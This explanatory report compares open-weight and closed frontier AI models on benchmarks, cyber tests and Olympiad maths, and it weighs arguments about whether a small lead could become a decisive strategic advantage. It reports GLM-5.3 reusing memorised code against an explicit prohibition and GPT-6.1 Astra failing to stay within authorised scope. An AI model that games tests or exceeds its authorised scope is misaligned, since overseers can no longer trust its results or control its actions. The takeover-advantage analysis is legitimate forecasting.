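DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which was then 50 days old. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's private testing put the model closer to GPT-5, which was 260 days old. V4 Pro nearly matched the top American models in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning, cyber security and software development. The Decoder cautioned that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI described the gap as widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it fairly steady.

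Remembering training data can raise scores as well. The security company Irregular asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to find faults that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had forbidden it. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so memory makes the gap look too small only if open models benefit more from it. Irregular's results do not establish that they do.

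### Public and private tests compared

In 2026 WeirdML's maintainers compared open and closed models on nine public benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and eight private ones, including FrontierMath and both versions of ARC-AGI. On most benchmarks they set a threshold at every 5% of the score. They recorded when a closed model first crossed each threshold and how long an open model took to follow. The comparison produced about 110 intervals.

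Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The researchers concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On both sets, the gap was smallest around R1's release and grew afterwards. The two sets have no tests in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth was real.

The factor of two is less certain, because the two sets differ in more than secrecy:

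- **Subject:** all three tests that the researchers classed as reasoning were private, and reasoning had the largest gap. Open models may be weaker at reasoning whether or not the questions are secret.
- **Source of the scores:** developers reported many of the older public scores themselves, while independent testers ran most of the private tests.
- **Leaks:** OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, and ARC Prize has to send its semi-private puzzles through the companies' own services. Either could have raised closed models' scores and made the private gap look too long.

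Hosting could also exaggerate the gap on private tests. To keep their questions secret, Epoch AI, METR (a non-profit that tests AI models) and the people behind WeirdML run Chinese open models through other companies that promise not to keep the data. These companies may introduce faults that slightly weaken the models and are easy for testers to miss. The researchers could not rule this out. Comparing several hosts would catch some of these faults.

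The eight-to-ten-month figure measures how long each lead lasted before an open model ended it, not how far behind the newest open model was. One of Kimi K2.5's intervals was about ten months, although the researchers accepted that Kimi itself was less than ten months behind. The figure should therefore be compared with the 286 and 256 days that open models took to pass o3 and GPT-5 on the ECI, not with Epoch AI's four-month average. Those times are also between eight and ten months, so the ECI does not seem to understate the gap much.

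### Cyber attacks

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported shorter lags on its own cyber tests. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

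AISI also placed models inside simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a multi-step attack. On this long, realistic work, GLM-5.2 was just under seven months behind, about twice its 3.4-month lag on the Artificial Analysis index. AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had few networks, and it could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so by its tests open models were catching up.

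AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test, ExploitBench, as measuring whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete attack. The other was a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

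| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Vulnerabilities (of 41) that gave full control | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Network attack, average steps completed (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

These gaps look much larger than a lag of four to seven months because the leading models had just improved sharply. AISI counted the gains from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, among the largest it had seen. After such a jump, a model only a few months behind can still fail at most of what the leader can do. AISI warned that the lag it reported for GLM-5.2 did not predict how soon open models would match GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

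Zhipu's model page, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model state of the art on CyberGym, a public test of finding vulnerabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it 6 to 7 months behind closed models on Epoch AI's combined cyber index. Both can be true because CyberGym covers only one part of an attack, but someone who read only Zhipu's claim would think the gap had closed.

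Even so, GLM-5.3 was capable enough to do damage. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a fault before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to identify the fault. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Photographs and long tasks

Epoch AI's furniture test uses 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly, some with deliberate mistakes. The model receives the manual, a tool for enlarging the image and a Python interpreter. To get credit for spotting a mistake, it must identify the faulty step and describe the problem correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, while the best model of November 2025 scored 28%, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini*. IT之家 reported that Kimi K3, the best open model, was about seven months behind on this test,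 compared with about 4.4 months on general ability.

Each score is based on only 60 photographs, so its standard error is about six points. The best score rose by about five points a month, so one standard error equals more than a month of lag. Epoch AI found it hard to tell how far the results applied to other physical tasks.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its evidence on open models is old. By the spring of 2026, its latest estimate for a Chinese open model was for Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. That horizon was just under an hour, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out eight months before Kimi. In January, METR (2026) introduced a new task set with 31 long tasks, up from 14, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. None was Chinese, according to the LessWrong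 user louismegatron.

The security research group Lyptus Research has newer estimates, but only for cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that open models were about 5.7 months behind on the group's 291 tasks. Time horizons on those tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

The token limit made a bigger difference than the lag between open and closed models. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours when Lyptus limited it to two million tokens and 10.5 hours when the limit was ten million. At the recent rate of progress, an increase of that size takes about ten months. A tester who gave closed models more tokens than open ones could create a lag longer than the one Lyptus found.

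### The Olympiad result that DeepSeek matched

The International Mathematical Olympiad asks secondary-school students to write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. In November DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six. It took an open model a little over four months from OpenAI's announcement to match the score, about as long as R1 took to match o1-preview.

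The competition's own judges graded neither OpenAI's result nor DeepSeek's. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof independently and required them to agree. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that "mathematical experts" assessed the model's best proofs, but does not name them. The organisers did certify Google DeepMind's gold-medal score.

OpenAI and DeepSeek tested their models on the same problems under different conditions. OpenAI said its model worked under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. DeepSeek ran a large search instead. For each problem, its model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. In each round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the critiques and wrote 512 revised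 proofs, so a single problem could require more than 8,000 proofs. OpenAI did not disclose how much computation its model had used.

OpenAI described its model as a general reasoning model, whereas DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 specifically to write proofs. OpenAI also tested its model within days of the competition, while DeepSeek published its result after solutions had been online for months. There is no evidence that DeepSeek trained on those solutions, but the later test makes this harder to rule out.

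DeepSeek seems to have found a real method. R1's training had relied on checking final answers, which proofs don't have. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a verifier to score proofs 1, 0.5 or 0, using examples that mathematicians had scored. Because the verifier could give the right score but list faults that did not exist, they trained another model to check those faults. They then rewarded the proof-writing model for good proofs (weight 0.76) and for judging its own proofs accurately (0.24). With heavy search, the same model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human had scored 90, so its ability was not limited to six well-known problems.

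The Olympiad score may also have been easier to reach than OpenAI's announcement suggested. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), which first appeared in July, reported a gold-level result from repeatedly checking and correcting a model's proofs, a procedure that works with different models. If a good procedure could bring existing models to gold, DeepSeek's matching score does not show that its model was as good as OpenAI's experimental one.

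### When a narrow test exaggerates the gap

A developer's score on a test of one skill depends on its priorities as well as its ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 do not accept images, so the furniture test leaves out two of the strongest open models. Kimi's seven-month lag on that test is weak evidence of how well open models write code. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a separate article about a skill when they find a striking gap.

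Government testers sometimes give the closed models an advantage. For the Kimi K3 comparison, AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which the public versions keep. This is the right way to measure those models' full capabilities, but it overstates what an ordinary customer could get. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

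Equal token limits also put cheaper models at a disadvantage. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, louismegatron applied this formula to METR's older data and calculated that two runs of a Chinese model would usually match one run of its American rival, with an exception for Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5, but called the estimate naive.

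The formula assumes that a model does not keep making the same mistake and that someone can recognise the successful attempt. In ordinary office work, checking several answers may cost more than running the model. Repeated attempts are more useful to an attacker, who knows at once whether an attack has worked. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model did so in six or seven. If Kimi's true rate is 10%, about ten attempts would give it the same chance of success as one attempt by the strongest closed model. However, AISI's simulation had no active defenders, and in a real network nine failures might alert them.

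### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every comparison here depends on models that outsiders could test, and the strongest closed model at a given time may not be among them. Open laboratories also have unreleased models, so the bias depends on which side waits longer:

lag in first having a capability = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If OpenAI holds a model back for five months and DeepSeek for one, a measured lag of four months between their releases means that DeepSeek reached the same capability eight months after OpenAI.

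OpenAI withheld at least one stronger model in 2026. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI already had this newer model when Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly passed GPT-6 Astra in October. Unlike o3-preview, which ARC Prize had tested, GPT-6.1 Astra had no public score, so nobody outside the company could tell whether Kimi had passed the newer model too.

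OpenAI sometimes publishes work by models it has not released. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by one such model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians can use these to confirm that the model solved particular problems, but not to work out how often it failed or how much each solution cost. Without that information, they cannot place the model on an index or measure how long an open model takes to match it.

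Safety delays make this problem worse. If OpenAI spends an extra two months making a model safe to release, and open laboratories release theirs as quickly as before, the measured lag falls by two months even though no follower has improved.

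## Whether the lead belonged to OpenAI or to closed laboratories in general

OpenAI had the highest-scoring released model on the ECI about 93% of the time from September 2024 to June 2026, but closed rivals passed most of its models months before any open model did. Since June 2026, OpenAI has shared the top places with Anthropic and, on another index, with Google.

### How Google, xAI and Anthropic followed o1

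The dates and scores in this table come from Epoch AI's May 2026 edition of the index, in which o1 scored 142.83. The scores for Google and xAI are for slightly later versions of the models.

| Company | First reasoning model | Days after o1-preview | Score | Points below o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 December 2024 | 98 | 136.39 | 6.4 |
| xAI | Grok-3 mini, 19 February 2025 | 160 | 141.19 | 1.6 |
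| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 165 | 142.03 | 0.8 |

None of the three passed o1, though xAI and Anthropic scored well within its margin of error. DeepSeek reached a comparable level before any of them. Its R1 was the first model from outside OpenAI to pass o1-preview on the index, one day before Google's updated Flash Thinking model. On the day R1 came out, the best closed model outside OpenAI scored more than four points below it, so in January 2025 only OpenAI led the open models.

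xAI and Anthropic released their models about a month after DeepSeek had published its recipe, so they may have learned from it. Five weeks is probably too short to build Claude 3.7 Sonnet from scratch, but it could be long enough to change the reasoning stage of its training.

Google took first place on 25 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 145.07 on the ECI, about two points above o1. (The more expensive o1-pro has no ECI score.) Google kept the lead for 22 days, until OpenAI released o3. Google regained the lead on 18 November with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45, and held it for 23 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.3 points higher, too little to show that it was the better model.

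### Seventeen leading models, three companies

Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but that count includes changes between models of the same company. In Epoch AI's later edition, with data to about 1 September 2026, nine of the 17 changes moved first place from one company to another, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced its own model.

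When leads are counted by company, OpenAI's lasted much longer than seven weeks. It led for 194 days from the release of its first reasoning models, 216 days from o3 and 180 days from GPT-5.2. In total, it led for 590 of the 635 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

Epoch AI treats any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader, so small revisions can alter the sequence. In the May edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro put Google in the lead for a third time, for two weeks in February and March 2026. The later edition scores that model two points lower, and it never leads. The change of leader in June was just as uncertain. ProPakistani, a news site, reported at the time that Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, which gave Anthropic its first lead since June 2024. Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-4's long lead puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, while the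 later edition puts Fable ahead by 0.8.

OpenAI regained a clearer lead with GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In separate scores by field, Astra reached a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong (2026) named as the two highest on the ECI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Google had led the Artificial Analysis index shortly before, but PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) then placed GPT-6.2 Astra second.

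Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times that the record passed from one laboratory to another between GPT-4 and a model that scored 174. If it counts in the same way, three of those changes came after June 2026 and nine in the 27 months before. First place now seems to move between companies more often than it did when OpenAI was releasing o1 and o3.

### How long closed rivals took

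The next table uses the later edition to compare how long closed rivals and open models took to pass each OpenAI release. Unlike the May edition, the later one includes an open model that passed GPT-5.2.

| OpenAI release | First closed rival to pass it | Days | First open-weight model to pass it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January version | 131 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
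| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 220 |
| o3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | GLM-5.1 | 243 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | Kimi K3 | 217 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 | None by 2 August 2026 | More than 100 |

From o1 to GPT-5.2, closed rivals took about four months on average to catch up with OpenAI's models, and open models took about eight. The long wait for a rival to catch up with o3 depends on a margin of 0.15 points. xAI's Grok 4, released 84 days after o3, scored that far below it in this edition but slightly above it in the May one. Among open models, GLM-5.1 scored 0.9 points above GPT-5 in this edition but just below it in the May one, where the first to pass GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, released 13 days after GLM-5.1. The figure for Kimi K3 uses its launch date, about two weeks before Moonshot expected to publish the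 weights.

The gap in points can also be split into a part that OpenAI held alone and a part it shared with its nearest closed rival. A negative number in the middle column means the rival was ahead of OpenAI, and one in the last column means the open model was ahead of the rival.

| Date | OpenAI's lead over the best closed rival | That rival's lead over the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 7.5 (Google) | −4.6 |
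| 16 April 2025 | 2.4 (Google) | 4.9 |
| 7 August 2025 | 3.1 (xAI) | 2.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | 2.0 (Google) | 6.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | 5.8 (Anthropic) | 4.9 |
| 16 July 2026 | −0.8 (Anthropic) | 5.2 |

The share of the lead over open models that belonged to OpenAI alone rose and fell. In December 2025, Google shared more than three-quarters of that lead, but when GPT-5.5 came out the following April, OpenAI held more than half of it alone. Anthropic eliminated that advantage in less than seven weeks.

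### Closed weights are not enough

Many companies that keep their weights private have never been near the top. Mistral's closed model Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about four points below R1, an open model released more than three months earlier. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, scored about eight points below GPT-5.5 Pro and less than three points above the best open model.

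The lead has belonged to two or three American companies at a time rather than to closed laboratories in general. In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the index, and only OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly ahead of it. It scored higher than the best models from Google, Meta and xAI, though its lead over Google's was 2.7 points and the margins of error overlapped. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States.

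### What a shared lead means for secrets

A method known only to OpenAI cannot have been necessary to reach the level of o1, o3, GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, because other companies reached those levels without it. It also cannot explain why open developers took about twice as long as Google or Anthropic. At most, it could explain the weeks or months before the first closed rival matched each model.

OpenAI could still have had valuable secrets if its rivals compensated in other ways, such as by using more chips. Closed companies might also know many of the same unpublished methods. Secrecy would then still help keep open developers behind, but OpenAI could not protect that advantage alone, because the same methods could leak from Google or Anthropic.

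### Computing power, data, staff and parallel discovery

Amodei's argument about scale predicts a shared lead, since several companies can afford very large training runs. Epoch AI's estimates, which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training computation at about nine times R1's, give the argument some support. Among the closed companies, though, computation predicts the ranking poorly. xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated seven or eight times as much as GPT-5 and scored about three points lower, although Epoch AI calls both computation estimates speculative. A company probably needs a lot of computing power to stay near the top, but xAI's result shows that this is not enough. A better test would be a company whose supply of chips grew suddenly while its staff and data stayed much the same.

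If data mattered most, different companies should lead in different fields, depending on what data they had collected or bought. The late-2026 results roughly fit this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming test, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of business workflows, Gemini led with 53.9%, followed by Fable with 51.4% and Astra with 41.4%. But a company that used more of its computation on programming could produce the same pattern. Lambert's account of the market for training environments suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. If open models catch up in a field soon after its environments become cheap, a lack of data was probably holding them back.

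Researchers who change employers could spread a method among American companies before it reaches developers elsewhere. Thinking Machines is a partial test, because OpenAI's former technology chief founded it. Its first model, Inkling, scored 148.7 in July 2026, still below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier. Its founder's experience at OpenAI was evidently not enough for the company to keep up. However, one young company is weak evidence, and Google or Anthropic might gain much more from hiring the same person. A better test would compare the dates when researchers moved with later jumps in their new employers' results.

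Several laboratories may also have worked out reasoning training independently. DeepSeek had published GRPO before o1 appeared. Epoch AI dates a sharp acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories. The dating is too rough to show what any of them was doing before OpenAI's announcement on 12 September 2024. Dated records of each company's first successful experiments could show whether it made the discovery in parallel, before the announcement, or just afterwards, probably prompted by it.

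Parallel work by different laboratories, helped by OpenAI's announcement and DeepSeek's paper, probably best explains how quickly reasoning models spread in early 2025. It does not explain why open models stayed behind once the basic method was public. Differences in computing power and data are more plausible reasons, but we cannot tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

### Who led inside the companies

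Comparing released models does not show which company had the best model internally. OpenAI had already demonstrated o3-preview when Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in March 2025, so Google's three-week lead may reflect release schedules more than ability.

The same objection applies to OpenAI's own lead. GPT-5.5 Pro led the ECI in April 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from the same month, has no ECI score. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, says that selected partners had been using Fable 5.2 for some time before its release. The start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about the limits of quantum computing, and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the model was Fable 5.2.

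OpenAI may therefore have been further ahead than the index suggests, or not ahead at all. Either way, its unreleased models cannot explain why open models trailed those Google and Anthropic had released. To show that OpenAI had a longer internal lead, someone would need independently checked scores showing when each company first had a model at a given level. ARC Prize's test of o3-preview provides such a score for one model on one kind of puzzle, but there is no matching test of what Google or Anthropic had in December 2024.

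## Whether a steady lag can become a decisive advantage

OpenAI gained customers and publicity from leading by a few months with o1 or o3, but no power over its rivals. Some people worry about small leads because later models could speed up research so much that a few months would bring as much progress as decades at the ordinary pace. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to allow "complete world domination". A company or country could have such an advantage and choose not to use it.

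### Lag multiplied by speed

At a steady pace, the capability gap equals the leader's rate of progress, g, multiplied by the follower's lag, L. The 8-point gap on the ECI in early 2026 therefore fitted a lag of six to seven months better than Epoch AI's headline figure of four months, which would imply a gap of about 5 points.

While g and L stay the same, so does the gap in points. But ECI points are arbitrary units, so the difference in what the models can do could grow even while the gap stays constant. Task length is easier to interpret. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every D months, the leader can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower can.

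| Doubling time | Lag | Length of the leader's tasks relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 6 months | 8 times |
| 2 months | 3 months | 2.8 times |

When the leader can handle 16-hour tasks, the follower can handle tasks of nearly six hours in the first and third cases, but only two hours in the second. Faster progress therefore helps the leader only if the follower's lag does not shrink in proportion. People who disagree about whether a small lead could become decisive largely disagree about whether the lag shrinks as progress speeds up.

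AI would probably shorten some parts of a lag but not others. Suppose a follower needs four months for research and two more to obtain chips. If AI doubles the speed of research but chips still take two months, the lag falls from six months to four. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every two months, the leader would then handle tasks four times as long as the follower's.

The leader might also speed up alone. Suppose both sides gain 14 points a year and the follower is six months, or 7 points, behind. If the leader then doubles its pace and the follower does not, the gap reaches 21 points after a year. The leader would have had the follower's current score nine months earlier, so the lag is now nine months. The gap has tripled while the lag has grown by only half, so a lag in months can look fairly stable while the follower's score falls much further behind.

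### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress was gradual. He was responding to people who cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". They inferred that many projects would share the growth through trade and copying, so the leader would always face rivals only slightly less powerful than itself.

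Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast but drew a different conclusion:

1. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country of the day could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years.
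3. Leaks and spying will not speed up nearly as much, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.
4. A leading project can live on investors' money for several years, so it does not have to sell its discoveries.
5. One project could therefore build up a lead of the necessary length and keep it.

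He put the chance of this at 30% or more, assuming progress of the kind Christiano described. He also answered the objection that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his simple model, every project can use all public discoveries and its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries has the most to build on, so it advances fastest even if everyone else together discovers far more.

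Open models have trailed OpenAI's by about four to nine months, which is within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years. If progress were 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, those lags would equal 33 to 75 years of progress at that era's pace. At ten times the speed, they would equal only three to eight years, well short of 30. The comparison also moves from countries to companies, and a company with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's would still lack a country's army, territory and industry unless it took control of a government.

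### The mistake Kokotajlo found

A few months later Kokotajlo decided that the fifth step was wrong. He had confused "leads measured in number-of-hoarded-ideas with leads measured in clock time".

In Kokotajlo's words, "Clock-time leads shrink automatically as the pace of innovation speeds up". Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower discovers 100 ideas a year, so the follower is a year behind. If everyone starts discovering ideas ten times as fast, the follower needs only about five weeks to find those 100, and the leader would need 1,000 private ideas to stay a year ahead.

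He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If instead 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks greatly.

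Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, and that leads of that length were reasonably common. He also thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably gain such an advantage.

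One reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said his model was not built to settle this. If the reader was right, a shrinking lag is less reassuring than it sounds. In the third row of the table above, the follower has halved its lag, yet the leader still handles tasks 2.8 times as long as the follower's.

The correction seems to apply strongly to OpenAI, because most of what drove its progress was apparently public, or its closest rivals could find it themselves.

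### Why near-equal rivals might hold a leader back

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods if progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. To have more computing power than all its rivals combined, a project would need to account for a large share of the world's spending, which he thought would make it more like a coalition of states than a company.

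Another objection in the discussion that followed Kokotajlo's post was financial. A company that keeps its discoveries off the market earns less than rivals that sell theirs, so it can buy fewer chips. In a very fast-growing economy, the investors who could afford to support it one year might be relatively poor three years later. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his fourth step. Another reader suggested that the company could sell access to a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI does this too, although selling a model's answers gives rivals material for distillation.

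Rivals could also combine against the leader. Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult, because they would have to keep their shared research from the leader, and a large coalition leaks more than a single company. He thought that if they succeeded, the coalition would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage. But rivals may not need a formal alliance, because the leader would still depend on suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If ASML disliked the leader's terms, it could wait six months and sell to the follower, whose AI would by then be about as good as the leader's had been. Being able to wait puts ASML in a strong position to demand part of the leader's profits.

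This reply holds only if six months is too short for the leader to make its rivals irrelevant. At the recent rate of progress, the leader gains about 7 ECI points in that time, roughly the difference between o1 and GPT-5. A gain of that size is valuable to customers but far from enough to replace ASML.

### RAND's model of a growing lead

Sytsma's model, published by RAND, has two competing economies, a leader and a follower. He assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. The leader has what he calls a "decisive economic advantage" when its lead keeps growing because of its own effects and the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. This advantage would not automatically bring military or political control.

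The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in several respects:

- **Technology (x):** how good its AI systems are.
- **Deployment (z):** how widely its economy uses them.
- **Hardware (h):** its chips, data centres and energy supply.
- **Capital:** its other productive assets, which matter separately when investment responds slowly.

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means equality and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. The leader starts with a temporary advantage from outside the model, such as better research organisations. Once that ends, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations determine what happens:

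yearly change in x = λx·x + β·z

yearly change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

When λx and λz are negative, they describe how fast copying and the spread of technology close the gaps. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it widely, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. A lead closes if λx + λz is below zero and λx·λz is greater than β·ρ. This means copying and the spread of technology must close the gaps faster than the feedback between use and improvement widens them.

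Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, and the leader starts with a gap of 0.5 in both technology and deployment, which puts it at about 1.65 times the follower's level in each.

- If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap shrinks at 10% a year. After ten years the leader is only 1.2 times as far along.
- If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap grows at 10% a year. After ten years the leader is 3.9 times as far along.

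In both cases the follower copies equally fast, so fast copying does not guarantee that a lead will close.

Scarce hardware slows the leader at first by limiting how widely it can deploy AI, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI and learn from that use. If μ is the effect of extra income on hardware, and a negative λh closes the hardware gap, a lead can widen when β·μ is greater than λx·(λh + μ). With λx and λh both at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, β must be above 0.2. A chip shortage can therefore protect the country that was already ahead. Slow investment only delays the growth of the income gap.

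The remaining possibility is a positive λx, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. Better AI then speeds up the leader's AI research by more than copying helps the follower, so in his model the gap always grows.

A moving lead like OpenAI's could persist in this model without any such feedback, as long as the leader kept its outside advantage. Suppose copying closes 20% of the technology gap each year, while the leader's additional chips or better researchers add 0.1. The gap settles at 0.5, but it starts to close if the leader loses that advantage.

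### What Sytsma's simulations add

Since nobody knows the real values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the results after 20 years for the case where investment responds quickly.

| Length of head start | Lead closes | Lead widens, but income gap stays under 100 times | Income gap reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
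| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but had almost no effect on whether the lead closed, which depended on the strength of the feedbacks. In the middle column's runs, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's by year 20.

Sytsma makes clear that these percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs should have had a positive value, which guarantees a growing gap. Of the 2,024 runs in which the income gap reached 100 times, 1,942 had a positive λx. In the roughly 1,500 runs without a positive λx, where better AI did not outpace copying, the lead closed in slightly more than half and the income gap reached 100 times in about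 one in twenty.

Sytsma had no historical evidence for the upper end of that range. He derived it partly by assuming that a quarter of the leader's gain in research speed would remain exclusive to it after copying. Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed about how much of the gain stays exclusive, so the simulations cannot settle their dispute.

Sytsma's simulations are more useful for showing what the follower could do. Sytsma tested a package of strong measures, including chip restrictions, that the follower imposed once the leader's income was five times its own. The measures prevented a 100-fold gap 93% of the time in runs without an intelligence explosion, but only 12% of the time in runs with one.

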